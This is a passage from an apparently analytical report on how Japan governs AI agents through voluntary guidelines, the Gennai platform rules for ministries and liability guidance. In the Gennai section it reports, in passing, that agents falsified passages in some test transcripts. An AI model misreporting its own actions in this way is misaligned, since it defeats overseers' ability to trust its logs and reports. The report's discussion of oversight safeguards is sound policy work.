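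Suppose the agent starts ordering far too much ice cream. The model's developer can't know how much is normal for one shop in a cold week, so its circuit breaker will probably catch only cruder faults, such as an agent repeating the same action hundreds of times. The provider is better placed to spot the problem, because it can see whether other customers' agents are doing the same thing. The retailer needs to decide beforehand who may switch the agent off and how staff will order stock until it is working again.

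The secretariat divided up human approval steps in the same way. The developer would build the model to work with them, the provider would supply the approval function, such as a request in a chat window, and the business user would design the procedure. The hardest task is deciding which actions need approval, and as Matsushita observed, nobody has a settled method. The draft leaves this decision to the business user, who often knows least about how agents fail but knows which mistakes would hurt the business most. A provider could help by setting sensible defaults, such as requiring approval for any payment to a new supplier.

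Other entries cover the accounts and passwords that agents use, the reliability of what they store in memory, and the division of responsibility between people and AI. For agents that work together, the secretariat suggested shared activity logs and a system for reporting incidents. The secretariat drew on existing work, including joint guidance from the cybersecurity agencies of five English-speaking countries. The draft is only a basis for discussion, and the secretariat asked panel members whether agents should have their own chapter and whether any measures would be too difficult.

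### From Operator to detailed guidance

OpenAI released Operator, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser, in January 2025, as Matsushita notes. Version 1.1 of the guidelines came out two months later and did not define agents. MIC added agents to its list of topics eight months after Operator's release, and the ministries published their first definition about 14 months after the release. Guidance that separates the tasks of developers, providers and business users is due about 26 months after it. In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks agents can complete doubles every eight months. If the same rate applies to agents' tasks in general, the length will grow about ninefold over those 26 months.

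Writing and discussing version 1.2 took only six of the first 14 months. The other eight passed before the work formally began, although agents were already well known. If the ministries had started in April 2025 and worked at the same speed, companies would have had the definition and the advice on least privilege by the end of September.

Operator is a somewhat arbitrary starting point. Counting from March 2025, when AI Worker went on sale in Japan, shortens each figure by two months. Companies could also find advice on least privilege elsewhere long before the ministries offered it. But a company that relied on the official guidelines would have waited more than a year for basic advice, then needed more time to put it into practice.

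Most of the delay comes from the publication schedule. Members send in suggestions by the end of October, and the ministries publish at the end of March. A risk that appears just before the October deadline can be in the guidelines after five months, but one that appears just after it has to wait about 17 months, and the average is 11. Members can sometimes raise a point later, as they did in February 2026, but a new subject that needs proper discussion will usually wait for the next round.

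### Is the yearly calendar a choice?

The guidelines do not require a yearly revision. In July 2025, a METI official said updates came about once or twice a year, with no fixed frequency (Shiho Nagano's *AIガバナンス関連施策の最新動向*, 2025). The ministries had published versions 1.01 and 1.1 only 126 days apart. For the next round, MIC decided against an interim update, and its timetable scheduled all the changes together at the end of the financial year.

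The Cabinet has moved faster with its AI Basic Plan, the national strategy that the AI Promotion Act provides for. It adopted the first plan in December 2025 and the second on 14 July 2026. The second plan promises an "active and constant" review of the system, including the Act itself, according to One Asia Lawyers' *グローバルビジネスと人権* (2026). The comparison is imperfect, because a basic plan sets out government policy and doesn't have to explain to a retailer how to supervise an agent. But a plan needs the agreement of the whole Cabinet, which the guidelines don't, and the Cabinet still agreed on a new one in less than seven months. The need for formal approval therefore can't be what limits the guidelines to one revision a year.

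Two ministries have to agree on every change to the guidelines, both panels have to see it, and the officials who write the drafts have other work. Meetings take up little of the time; METI's panel met for two hours in February and two in March. Collecting opinions, studying foreign documents and writing the text make up most of the work, and take about half a year under the present arrangements.

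Two rounds a year therefore look possible, but they would help only modestly. If each round still took five months from suggestions to publication, the guidelines would take between five and 11 months to address a new risk, and eight on average, which is only three months less than now. To respond within weeks, as the intrusions of July 2026 required, the ministries would need something faster than a new version, such as a short notice about a single problem. Security agencies already issue such notices when they find a dangerous flaw in widely used software.

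### What frequent changes cost small companies

A large company can assign someone to follow the guidelines, but in a small one that person may also handle the accounts and the computers. Suppose it takes two days to read a new version, compare it with the company's own rules and tell the staff. Annual revisions would then take two days a year, and quarterly revisions eight. With revisions that frequent, a small company might eventually decide, sensibly, to stop reading them.

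The guidelines are also getting longer. MIC and METI's *AI事業者ガイドラインの令和7年度更新内容* (2026) notes panel members' advice to keep in mind small businesses and local governments that are only starting to manage AI. Some of the pressure for more text comes from large companies, which one member of METI's panel said tend to ask for common standards and a fuller appendix. The member warned that too much standardisation could discourage companies from finding their own solutions. The October draft could make the guidelines even harder for small organisations to follow. Nihon Jiji Shimbun pointed out that the draft's tasks for business users, such as regularly checking activity logs and training staff, seem to assume a large company's IT department.

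The ministries are trying to make the guidelines easier to use. They have worked on a short guide for beginners and a chatbot to help readers use them, according to the law firm Oh-Ebashi (2026). The secretariat also wants to shorten the seven-page introduction and move the examples from companies into a separate volume. These changes would help, but a company with five employees still wouldn't know which measures for agents it can safely skip. Separate lists of essential and desirable measures would help such a company more than a shorter introduction.

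Revising only the parts that go out of date would also save work. The guidelines already have a main text for principles and an appendix for practical advice. The ministries could leave the principles alone for years and update the table on agents every few months, with the changes marked. The retailer would then check one table instead of a whole new version.

Much of the remaining work could go to providers. A provider with a thousand retail customers can tighten an agent's default permissions once, so that each retailer doesn't have to read the advice and change the settings itself. But providers depend on developers. At METI's February meeting, a member expected that providers would increasingly have to accept developers' models without being able to see how they work, and worried about giving providers too much of the responsibility.

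## Whether companies follow voluntary guidance

Supporters of soft law expect other pressures to substitute for penalties. Japan has several such pressures, but they affect large technology companies and banks much more than a retailer that rents an agent by the month.

### Pressures other than fines

Under the AI Promotion Act, the government can look into harmful uses of AI and advise the companies involved. One Asia Lawyers mentions press reports that it might also publish their names in some cases. Being named would worry a famous brand more than a software supplier little known outside its industry.

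Contracts can make guidance binding. Suppose the retailer that wants an agent to reorder stock has the provider agree in writing to follow the guidelines on least privilege. If the provider then lets the agent open the payroll, it has broken the contract, even though the guidelines are voluntary. METI has a checklist for AI contracts, which Nagano presented alongside the guidelines. Some suppliers have told MIC that customers ask them to comply with the guidelines (*AI事業者ガイドラインに関する事業者アンケート・ヒアリングの結果 概要*, MIC, 2025). The suppliers were uneasy because they thought the customers had mistaken flexible guidance for strict rules.

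Such contracts still seem rare. In MIC's October 2024 survey of companies, only one of the 32 respondents that had used the guidelines had cited them in an agreement with another organisation. The government can make similar demands as a buyer, through its rules for ministries.

A simpler option for customers is to ask whether a company is certified. An outside auditor can check a company against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Japan adopted it as a national standard in August 2025 and got its first accredited certification body for it in January 2026. The standard covers how a company manages AI, so a certificate doesn't show that a particular agent will behave well.

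Companies may also follow guidance to avoid regulation. When the Diet, Japan's parliament, passed the AI Promotion Act, committees in both houses asked the government to consider regulation if existing rules could not handle new risks. The government's November 2026 plan to introduce penalties makes regulation more likely. But one company's good behaviour won't prevent a law if its competitors behave badly, so each has a reason to leave following the guidance to others. The retailer also has little to fear from duties meant for providers of the most capable AI.

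The last pressure to follow the guidance comes from the courts. A judge deciding whether a company was careless may treat official guidance as a description of what a careful company does. That could matter a great deal to the company's lawyers and insurers, but only if somebody sues after a loss.

But cost gives companies a reason not to follow the guidelines. In the 2024 survey, one provider worried that following them could put it at a disadvantage, because many others didn't seem to take them seriously. Another company said that applying them to trial projects raised the cost so much that neither it nor its customer benefited.

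### Who knows the guidelines, and who uses them

The best available figures come from a web survey that MIC ran between 15 October and 7 November 2025 among member companies of five industry bodies (*AI事業者ガイドラインに関する事業者アンケートの結果 概要*, MIC, 2026). It can be compared with the previous year's smaller survey.

| | October 2024 | October to November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry bodies | 3 | 5 |
| Responses | 80, from 70 companies | 120, from 112 companies |
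| Knew the guidelines | 79% | 81% |
| Shared and used them company-wide | 19% | 35% |
| Had used them in managing AI | 40% | 46% |

The last row shows less than it seems to, because the questionnaire asked only whether the respondent's department had ever used the guidelines in its work. When a member of MIC's panel asked in February 2026 what counted as use, an official said the ministry hadn't defined the word and had left it to respondents, according to MIC's *ＡＩガバナンス検討会（第29回）議事概要* (2026). A company that once copied a paragraph into a training slide could therefore count the same as one that checks every AI project against the guidelines.

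Most of the reported uses were modest but sensible. Companies wrote or updated internal rules, told staff which guidance to consult, or worked out which risks mattered most to them. One respondent said it reviews its checklist and how it manages AI whenever the ministries revise the guidelines.

The rise from 40 to 46 percent may not be real, because samples this small could easily differ by six points by chance. The ministry also added two bodies to the survey in 2025, including the AI Governance Association, whose members have an obvious interest in the subject. The increase in company-wide use, from 19 to 35 percent, is harder to explain by chance, but the new respondents may account for part of it.

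Both surveys probably overstate how many companies across the economy use the guidelines. MIC published no response rate, and companies that had never heard of the guidelines had little reason to answer a questionnaire about them. For the 2024 survey, the ministry chose bodies it already dealt with that had relatively many members developing, providing or using AI. IT and communications companies supplied 61 percent of the responses. A broader JIPDEC survey of 1,107 companies in January 2026 found that 60 percent were still preparing to use AI as an organisation, with IT and finance ahead of other industries.

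There is also a smaller error in the opposite direction, because a company may follow some of the guidelines without knowing it. The panel member who asked about the word "use" pointed out that security standards for the finance industry already include parts of the guidelines, so a bank that follows those standards follows those parts too. This is a promising route for soft law because the bank has to read only one document, but it requires an industry body that writes standards and members that follow them.

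The 2025 survey gives a rough idea of how long companies take to adopt the guidelines, though it came before version 1.2 and so can't show whether any have adopted the advice on agents. About 18 months after version 1.0 came out, more than half of this favourable sample had still not used the guidelines. If the advice on agents spreads at the same speed, most such companies won't have used it by the autumn of 2027, about six months after its replacement is due. Many of them need it sooner, since a third of respondents already developed, provided or used advanced AI, a category that includes agents, and another 39 percent were considering it.

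A wider survey began on 7 October 2026. Nihon Jiji Shimbun reported that it covers 14 industry bodies under MIC, 18 under METI, and local governments. The results do not appear to be out yet. If the figures are lower than before, the most likely reason will be that the ministries surveyed more typical companies this time.

### Knowing without using

In its 2025 analysis, MIC concluded that many companies knew about the guidelines but couldn't use them. One gave up reading them because they were too long. Others found them too abstract to tell whether a particular case complied. A company that tests AI used the guidelines to look for gaps in its own work, but turned to AI companies' research papers for actual tests. The ministries had supplied checklists and worksheets to help companies apply the guidelines, but only 9 percent of respondents in the 2024 survey had used them.

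Having written rules doesn't ensure that employees follow them. GameBusiness.jp reported a survey of 328 desk workers in *AI利用ルール「運用済み」は管理層の35％、ルールがあっても半数近くは「守られているか確かめられない」* (2026). In the survey, 35 percent of managers reported having rules for AI use in operation. Where companies had rules, nearly half of respondents could not check whether people followed them. This is a serious weakness when companies use agents. For example, a retailer may require a person to approve every large order, but the rule doesn't protect anyone if an employee has turned off the approval step and the manager can't tell.

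Companies can do much better when they put people in charge of the work. LY Corporation, which runs the LINE messaging app and Yahoo! Japan, set up a department for AI ethics and governance in October 2023. The department writes internal rules, runs an advice desk and trains all staff. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun, LY consults the guidelines when it turns abstract policies into specific rules, and considers them unique in Japan because they also cover business ethics. But LY set up the department six months before version 1.0 came out, so the guidelines helped a company that had already decided to act. Companies that acted because of the guidelines are much harder to find.

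SoftBank, which has a seat on MIC's panel, uses the guidelines more widely. They provide criteria for risk checks on AI projects and for internal audits, training material for staff and managers, and a common vocabulary for talking to customers. Internal audits are especially useful because auditors check whether the rules are being followed.

In 2026 ASPIC, an association of cloud service companies, introduced a certification to help buyers of services with generative AI built in. To be certified, a provider has to disclose things customers usually can't see, such as which model the service uses and whether the model learns from what customers type in, and a third party checks the disclosure. ASPIC told MIC's panel that it had based the scheme on national policy, chiefly the guidelines. A small retailer could therefore benefit from the guidelines without reading them.

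Disclosure is easier to certify than safety, but a provider could disclose a poor safeguard and still be certified. The scheme would also need to cover what an agent can access, which actions it takes without approval and how to stop it if it is to help buyers. Scale is another limit, because ASPIC has run a similar certification for ordinary cloud services since 2008 and has certified 336, or about 19 a year.

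### What companies leave until later

The AI Governance Association asks its members to grade their own progress. In April 2025, 35 companies from industries including IT, banking, insurance and manufacturing took part. *AIガバナンスの現在地点とプライバシーガバナンスとの関係* (2025), by Hiroaki Sakuma, a director of the association, reports an average score of 2.51 points. Companies scored above 2.8 for writing down rules and setting up an organisation to manage AI, and lower for transparency and technical safeguards. Because the companies graded themselves, the differences between the scores are more informative than the scores themselves.

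Starting with rules and committees is natural because they cost less than rebuilding software, but even a good committee won't stop an agent with too much access from misusing it. Ten of the 35 companies already had AI whose output reached outsiders without a person checking or correcting it. One participant assessed risks only before a system went into operation and was still considering whether to add regular checks afterwards. A single assessment might be enough for a chatbot that never changes, but an agent that keeps gaining new tools needs regular checks.

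MIC's 2025 survey, which let respondents choose up to five priorities for managing AI, points to the same weakness. Security was the most common choice, picked by 67 respondents. Only 17 chose being able to check what an AI system had done, for example by keeping logs. Without logs, a retailer may never learn why its agent withdrew money from the wrong account.

Companies that only use AI did worse than the rest in the association's exercise, averaging 2.2. Sakuma suspected that they rely on the seller of a ready-made service for protection and can add little of their own. This is another reason to give providers more of the work.

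### Comply or explain for training data

On 25 August 2026, Japan's government also adopted a firmer kind of soft law, a code that urges generative AI companies to disclose an outline of the data and methods they use to train their models. Like Japan's corporate governance codes, it asks companies to comply with each principle or explain why they don't. Companies that accept all or part of the code notify the government and publish the information on their websites, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Urges AI Firms to Disclose Learning Data* (2026).

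The guidance's effect then depends on what counts as an explanation. In January, the Japan Association of New Economy, a business federation, complained that the draft did not make this clear. By August, the revised draft was firmer. In slides on it, the law firm Miyake told clients that if they said "we have no system" for answering questions, they would also have to say when they would have one. Sekiguchi (2026), in *Japan's AI code puts 'explain' to the test*, likewise found that the final version gave "explain" more substance.

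The government narrowed the code in other ways. The first draft, from December 2025, named the EU AI Act as one of its models and applied to anyone who had offered all or part of a generative AI system to the public. The revised draft dropped the EU law from its statement of purpose and generally excluded contractors who work for a developer. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, welcomed the narrower scope and the assurance that the code would not force companies to reveal trade secrets. Protecting trade secrets was reasonable, but the changes also show how companies can weaken a voluntary rule before it takes effect.

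Companies could file their responses from 26 October, ten months after the first draft. Five did so on the first day, including Google, the Japanese AI company ABEJA and SoftBank's AI subsidiary SB Intuitions, as Kanehiro Akinai reported in *生成AIの知財コード、届け出初日は5社 Googleは学習データの個別照会を実施せず* (2026). Google and ABEJA said they would not answer rights holders' questions about individual web addresses, so an illustrator can't use this process to find out whether Google trained its model on her website. No one in the government will judge whether Google's reason for refusing is good enough, because the office that receives the filings doesn't vet them.

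Still, she and anyone else who reads the public list now know that Google has refused. They wouldn't know even that if companies weren't asked to reply. The same method could work for agents. Providers could state what access their agents have by default, which actions need approval and which tests they have run, or publish their reasons for not saying. The retailer could then compare two ordering agents before buying one. These disclosures would help less with harm to outsiders, because a company whose systems an agent might break into has no reason to look up the agent's provider beforehand.

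### The Hiroshima reports

Since February 2025, organisations that develop advanced AI have been able to report publicly, on an OECD website, how they follow the Hiroshima AI Process's code of conduct. The first reports appeared on 22 April 2025, from 19 organisations, seven of them Japanese. By December 2025, 24 organisations had reported, according to One Asia Lawyers. Seven of the first 19 is a respectable share for Japan, but 24 is few for a worldwide scheme, and five more in about eight months is slow growth.

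Companies have little to gain from reporting if their customers don't know the scheme exists. In MIC's 2024 survey, before the reports began, 29 of 80 respondents had heard of the Hiroshima principles for developers, and 42 knew none of the international guidelines listed. As a more practical reward for reporting, committees in both houses of parliament asked the government to let companies reuse their Hiroshima reports to meet any reporting duties in Japanese law.

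The reports' main weakness on agents is their age. The first companies reported 11 months before MIC and METI defined an AI agent and 15 months before the intrusions of July 2026, so those first reports can't describe how a developer contains a model that did not yet exist. The reports are also limited to what companies know about themselves, and OpenAI was slow to understand the warning signs from its own agents.

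The 2025 AI Agent Index found that developers volunteer little information about the safety of agents specifically. The Hiroshima scheme could help by including a few specific questions about agents and requiring companies to answer them again whenever they release a much more capable agent.

### Would companies follow a law any better?

The AI Governance Association found that its members had made some progress on personal data and copyright, which Japanese statutes cover, but less on protection against misuse and attacks, especially among business users. This suggests that companies attend first to what the law requires. However, those laws are older than generative AI, so the difference may instead reflect the longer time companies have had to get used to them.

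Small companies might not follow a statute much better than they follow the guidelines. They say the obstacles are long documents, abstract wording and a lack of staff, and fines would remove none of these. A shop owner who can't tell whether she is a "provider" or a "business user" under the guidelines would have the same trouble with a law, and could be fined as a result.

The case for binding rules is stronger for developers and large providers than for the businesses that buy from them. Regulators would have fewer companies to check, these companies have the staff to comply, and their choices affect the safety of all their customers. A legal duty to sell agents with safe default settings would protect a retailer that buys one, even if the retailer never read the guidelines or the law.

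## The government's own rules for agents in ministries

The Japanese government also uses AI agents in its own ministries, where it writes the rules, runs the software and can see what the agents do. This makes the ministries the closest thing to a fair test of agile governance for agents. If officials can't keep rules up to date there, they are unlikely to do so for companies whose systems they can't see.

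### Gennai and its agents

Gennai is a platform that gives officials generative AI for their daily work. The Digital Agency, which is in charge of the government's IT, built it and first tried it on its own staff in May 2025. It has more than 40 applications, including a chatbot, a translator and a tool for searching ministers' past answers in parliament. By 29 May 2026, about 100,000 officials had access, according to the agency's progress report for that month, and the plan was to reach about 180,000. Gennai is still on trial, and full use begins in the 2027 financial year, when ministries will have to pay for it from their own budgets.

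On 20 October 2026, the agency began adding agents. *政府職員18万人の生成AI「源内」、AIエージェント環境の提供を開始 安全ルール「源内基準」を公表* (Akinai, 2026) describes two tools, which the agency compares to Anthropic's Claude Cowork and Claude Code.

| | Agent Chat | Gennai Kobo ("workshop") |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 October 2026, ministry by ministry | The agency aims for about December 2026 |
| What it can do | Reads files, searches the web and carries out several tasks from one instruction | Opens any website, runs commands, builds working software and links tens or hundreds of steps |
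| Who may use it | Officials who accept the warnings in a pop-up | Officials who reach a set standard, for example in an AI literacy check, and whom an administrator has confirmed |

Officials can also write "skills" for these agents, which set out how to do a particular job, including the criteria, the documents to consult and the exceptions. The agency wants ministries to share skills through a common library, which could save work in every ministry but would also spread the mistakes in any faulty skill. fnnews (2026), citing the Nikkei newspaper, reported in May that the government expected to use agents for more than 500 tasks, such as drafting budget requests and handling applications. Officials are still learning to work with agents. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *政府職員が自らAIエージェントを試作 デジタル庁が初のワークショップ、27組織34人参加* (2026), 34 officials signed up to build prototype agents at a workshop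 on 17 November, with help from about 20 advisers from 11 AI companies.

### The standard of October 2026

The agency published its rules, the Gennai standard, on the day it launched Agent Chat. It wrote them with help from Japan AISI and assigned duties to three groups. Users are the officials who work with Gennai. Administrators include each ministry's chief AI officer and the people who manage its IT. Developers are the Digital Agency staff who build and run the platform.

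The first principle for users is to use AI actively and not shy away from it too much. Users also have to check, approve, correct or stop the AI's work at suitable points, and they may not copy output into official documents without checking it. They should compare important facts with the original sources and redo calculations by another method. They may not switch to an unapproved AI service for convenience. They may use AI to look someone up only when their job requires it, and they may not guess at the person's beliefs, predict what the person will do or compile a file on them from several sources. An agent could compile such a file in minutes, so this rule matters more for agents than it did for chatbots.

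Administrators track use and costs, control access and take safety measures. Developers must keep the development, final testing and live environments apart, so that untested changes don't reach officials at work. They must also separate the right to develop the software from the right to operate it, get approval for changes to the live system, keep permissions to a minimum and make the audit logs unalterable. The last rule is sensible, given that METR found that agents had falsified passages in some of the transcripts from OpenAI's tests. But an unalterable log only prevents later changes, so if an agent writes its own account of what it did, the account may still be wrong from the start.

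Japanese ministries sort information into three levels of confidentiality, and Gennai accepts the lower two. Level 2 is roughly information that a ministry wouldn't publish but doesn't treat as secret. Each ministry can set tighter limits. Le Fil IA's *Agents IA* (2026), an AI-written summary of a French news article, reports that the standard bans level 3 information. According to the agency's slides from September 2026, its contracts prohibit suppliers from training their models on what officials enter, and the processing stays in Japan.

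### One notice, step by step

Suppose an official has to announce a new deadline for a subsidy. She asks Agent Chat to update the date in a folder of guidance documents and draft a notice to applicants.

She has already accepted the warnings in the pop-up. Before she starts, she checks that the folder contains nothing above level 2, backs up the important files and limits the agent to that folder. She reviews what it is about to do, and afterwards checks what it has done. If it has also changed the deadline in last year's archived guidance by mistake, she can restore the file from her backup.

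Next she checks the date in the draft notice against the original decision. She can't paste the draft into an official document without checking it, and she can't blame the agent if applicants miss the deadline because the date was wrong. Under the standard, officials make the final decision and answer for the result.

The notice brings in hundreds of emails, and she would like the agent to answer them by itself. This would count as high risk under the government's procurement guideline for generative AI. The guideline's short risk questionnaire covers whether an error could have serious consequences, who will use the system, and whether a person judges the output before anyone relies on it. The guideline gives the example of an email reply sent without an official checking it, which is high risk even if only one ministry uses the system and the work isn't especially sensitive. She would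 have to report her plan, and her ministry's chief AI officer would take it to a government advisory board.

Gennai Kobo has stricter rules. Officials must define the task, the data, the outside connections and the scope of the work, then check that the result is safe before running or publishing it. If something looks wrong, they must stop at once and tell an administrator. They also may not run anything they don't understand, which is the hardest rule to follow. The agency advertises Kobo as needing no specialist knowledge, yet a job can involve hundreds of commands, so an official who can't read code will have to either give up on long jobs or break the rule. Longer jobs also give an agent more chances to make mistakes. An agent with a 2 percent chance of error at each step would finish 100 steps without a mistake only about 13 percent of the time.

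Most of these safeguards depend on a busy person remembering them. Software could handle some of them, for instance by making the backup automatically. At an advisory board meeting in March 2026, Kawasaki, a parliamentary vice-minister, warned that having people watch for every risk could become unmanageable. He suggested building the limits on confidential input into the system, according to the Digital Agency's minutes, *第3回 先進的AI利活用アドバイザリーボード* (2026).

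### Why ministries can't ignore the rules

An official who ignores her ministry's rules disobeys her employer and can face discipline, unlike a company that ignores the AI Guidelines for Business.

The government approved the first version of the procurement guideline on 27 May 2025 and the second on 12 June 2026, according to the Digital Agency's *The Guideline for Japanese Government's Procurements and Utilizations of Generative AI* (2026). Ministries are bound too, because the guideline, despite its name, belongs to a class of documents they must comply with. It isn't a statute, though, and no regulator will fine a ministry that doesn't comply. It doesn't apply to systems that handle state secrets or sensitive security information, and local governments can decide for themselves whether to use it.

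The guideline affects suppliers through contracts. Officials use checklists to decide what to demand from a supplier, such as information about the model and its performance, and consider whether to require the supplier to hand over data after an incident. A ministry buying for thousands of staff can insist on such terms, but the retailer renting one ordering agent by the month probably can't.

The second version contains few measures specific to agents, which the guideline attributes to how ministries were using AI at the time. Since 1 July 2026, however, the arrangements for oversight and incident handling have covered agents. If a system lets officials build agents, the ministry must also either restrict those that act without anyone judging their output or require officials to report them before use. In March, the board's secretariat explained that it had automatic email replies in mind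 for this rule, since major commercial services already offered them.

When a model gets a major update, the officials who run the system must check its quality, bias, security and cost before they offer it to colleagues. This rule handles the pace of change particularly well because the checks follow each major update rather than a fixed schedule, however often new models arrive.

### What the ministries report

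About once a quarter, each ministry's chief AI officer sends the advisory board a summary of the ministry's AI systems and how they are used. The ministry must also report serious problems when they occur and again after dealing with them. These reports should make the notice delay (the time before someone able to act learns of a risk) much shorter than for companies, which have no such routine.

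At the March meeting, a board member named Torisawa found the summary of the early reports too coarse to suggest what the government should do next. He wanted it to analyse systems rather than just count them, though he acknowledged that more detail would mean more work for ministries. The secretariat also said that there had been few high-risk cases so far, which may be good news or may mean that ministries don't always recognise them.

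### Confirming what can't be undone

The government is already considering adding more rules for agents to the procurement guideline. Akinai mentions a proposal that staff should confirm operations that nobody can undo, such as money transfers.

Requiring confirmation before irreversible actions is better than asking officials to step in at "suitable points", because it gives them a test. An official would need to confirm a notice to 3,000 applicants before it is sent, but not an edit to a file that has a backup. Irreversible actions should be rare enough in most office work for an official to check each one properly. Software could also enforce the rule by blocking payments until someone confirms them.

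The proposal would leave some gaps. Officials may disagree about whether a payment counts as irreversible, since a bank can sometimes recall it. An agent could also cause an irreversible leak through an action that looks harmless, such as opening a web address that contains confidential text. And officials need enough information on the screen to judge what they are confirming. An official who sees only "Pay invoice 4471?" can't tell that the agent took the account number from a forged email. She would need to see the payee, the amount and where the payment details came from.

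### Did the rules keep pace?

The Gennai standard came out the same day as Agent Chat, whereas companies waited more than a year for official guidance on agents. Adoption was also quick, because the pop-up and the access controls apply to everyone who opens the tool. If the agency finds a fault, it can change the software for every ministry.

But the government's rules were ready on time partly because it could choose when ministries started using agents. Ministries got Agent Chat 21 months after OpenAI released Operator in January 2025. MIC and METI can't ask every company in Japan to wait until their guidelines are ready.

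The government revised its procurement guideline no faster than its guidelines for business. The first and second versions were 381 days apart, compared with 368 days for the last two versions of the AI Guidelines for Business. The board discussed the draft on 10 March 2026, and the agency took public comments from 18 March to 8 April, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Agency opened consultation on guidelines for procurement and utilisation* (2026). Most of the new rules took effect on 1 September, nearly six months after the board's discussion, even though the government was writing them for its own staff.

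Kitamura, another board member, said in March that revising rules every six to twelve months had reached its limits. He proposed publishing changes as they happen, like software release notes. The secretariat replied that it was trying to keep the core of the guideline stable and make the details easy to change, and that it might eventually move the detailed examples out of the guideline. The Gennai standard similarly attaches detailed rules to a particular product, so the agency can revise them when it changes the product.

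How officials rate risk is a more serious weakness. According to Le Fil IA, the standard has only two risk levels, and users do the rating. The procurement guideline gives the final decision to the chief AI officer, but that officer may never hear of a case that a user wrongly rated as low risk. The user may be new to agents, in a hurry, and reluctant to fill in forms about purposes, risks and safeguards. Le Fil IA also reports that a register of high-risk uses is still under study. Without one, the ratings will be hard to check afterwards.

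Sending everything to the chief AI officers wouldn't work either. Board members worried that the officers would have too much to do and that ministries would judge similar cases differently. The agency could instead spot-check the low-risk ratings, using the logs it already has. The software could also automatically flag certain agents, such as any that can send messages outside the ministry.

The Digital Agency also has a conflict of interest, because it builds Gennai, promotes it, writes the rules for it and provides the advisory board's secretariat. The board's outside members do criticise the agency's work, but they mostly see what the ministries and the agency report. An independent auditor with access to the logs would be a better check.

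Few results are available yet. AiSeek's *源内の回答者71.7％が満足、週平均約1.83時間の短縮効果を推計* (2026), a machine-written summary, covers the agency's first survey of Gennai users, which had 6,439 respondents. About 72 percent were satisfied and 31 percent hardly or never used Gennai, so at least a few respondents must have been in both groups. More than half felt that they saved at least an hour a week. These figures are about Gennai as a whole and don't show how the agents perform. Satisfaction is also a poor measure of safety, because an official who hasn't noticed a mistake may still be satisfied. More useful measures would be how many agents act without a human check, how often officials stop one, and how many errors they find only after a notice has gone out.

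### What companies could copy

The agency plans to release Agent Chat and Gennai Kobo as open-source software around February 2027. Anyone will be able to use, change and sell it without paying for a licence. The September slides also list the system for managing several organisations and a dashboard for monitoring use. The release won't include the AI models, the government's data or the skills that officials have written.

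The agency has presented the standard as a model for companies. They could adopt parts of it before March 2027, when similar measures are due in the AI Guidelines for Business.

Separate environments, access controls and logs should carry over fairly well to a company that downloads Gennai, because they are part of how the system works. But the company doesn't also get a chief AI officer, an advisory board or a duty to report every quarter. It can remove the pop-up and give Kobo to staff who would have failed the literacy check. A large company could recreate most of these arrangements, but the retailer with five employees couldn't. The retailer is unlikely to run its own copy of Gennai anyway.

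The retailer might still benefit through a provider. The agency has invited companies to build services on the software, and one of them could sell an ordering agent with Gennai's safeguards already switched on. The provider would then have to keep it up to date. The agency said it would fix weaknesses in the first open-source version, released in April 2026, for the time being, but it didn't guarantee maintenance forever. When the agency finds a flaw in Gennai, it can repair the system that ministries share, but every company with its own copy will have to install the repair itself. The retailer may never find out whether its provider has done so.

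## Who is liable when an agent causes a loss

A company that must pay for damage its AI agents cause has a reason to prevent it, even if no regulator ever inspects the agents. Japan relies heavily on this incentive because it places few duties on companies before they release an agent. In its 2026 guidance on civil liability, METI also expected existing compensation rules to matter a good deal when AI causes harm.

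Suppose a provider could spend 1 million yen on a reliable spending limit that would save its customers 5 million yen in unwanted orders. If the provider expects to compensate them, building the limit saves it a net 4 million yen. If the customers bear the losses, the provider gets nothing back for the expense except any benefit to its reputation.

### Negligence, products and contracts

Most claims for compensation in Japan rest on negligence, product liability or a contract.

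Under Article 709 of the Civil Code, a victim claiming negligence has to show that someone could have foreseen the harm, failed to take the steps they should have taken, and so caused a loss. How much care a court expects depends on the danger, what is at stake, and what an ordinary person in the same job would do. An employer usually has to pay for an employee's negligence, but an AI agent isn't an employee and can't be negligent in the legal sense, so the court has to find a person or company whose negligence let the agent do the damage.

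Product liability is easier on victims because they don't have to prove carelessness. They need to show that a product lacked the safety it should normally have, and that this defect hurt someone or damaged property. But Japan's product liability law covers only movable goods. It applies if an agent built into a warehouse robot drives into a worker, but not if the same software, running on a server, deletes a customer file. (The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software too.)

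A contract between two companies can set in advance who will pay for which losses and cap the amount, but it usually gives no rights to outsiders whom the agent harms.

### METI's guidance on civil liability

METI's *Guidance on the Interpretation and Application of Civil Liability* (2026) is the main official attempt to explain how these rules apply to AI. Tadashi Otsuka, a law professor at Waseda University, chaired the study group that prepared it. The group worked through seven hypothetical cases because there were too few court judgments to rely on.

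The guidance interprets existing law and creates no new rules. It doesn't bind the courts, and METI acknowledged that judges might not adopt its interpretation.

The study group focused on harm to third parties, such as a pedestrian or a customer's customer. It mostly left aside disputes between a provider and the business that uses its AI, because those depend on the contract. It also kept its cases simple and said it had not examined open-source AI or situations in which the developer, provider and user are three separate companies. That is a large gap for agents, which often involve three separate companies.

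METI wanted to encourage companies to use AI by making liability more predictable. This is reasonable, but predictable liability may also encourage companies to use AI because they learn that they probably won't have to pay for losses.

The guidance gives the voluntary AI Guidelines for Business some legal weight. According to the study group, whether a company followed them doesn't by itself determine whether it was negligent. But a company that analysed its risks as the guidelines recommend would find it easier to argue that nobody could have foreseen an unusual failure. Taking sensible precautions against the risks it found would also count in its favour. Companies that ignore the guidelines therefore take a modest legal risk.

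### AI that assists and AI that replaces

The study group's main idea was to distinguish AI that helps a person decide, which METI calls "Assistive/Supportive AI" in English, from AI that people rely on in place of a person's judgement, which it calls "Dependable/Substitute AI".

| | Assistive AI | Substitute AI |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | A person makes it | The AI makes it, within set limits |
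| Business user's duty | Judge the output with the same care as if there were no AI | Build and run a sound process, without having to check every output |
| Developer's or provider's duty | Explain the AI's limits, and add safeguards where users can't handle a risk | Make the AI accurate and safe enough, keep it so, and explain when people should step in |

In one of the group's cases, a delivery driver follows an AI-planned route down a narrow road, a wheel slips off the edge of the road, and the cargo is damaged. The AI only assists, so the driver is probably negligent and the employer has to pay. The AI's supplier is unlikely to be liable if it had explained that drivers must check the road themselves. The group relied partly on a 2018 judgment by the Fukushima District Court, which rejected a driver's claim against the makers of a car navigation system after trees scratched the car.

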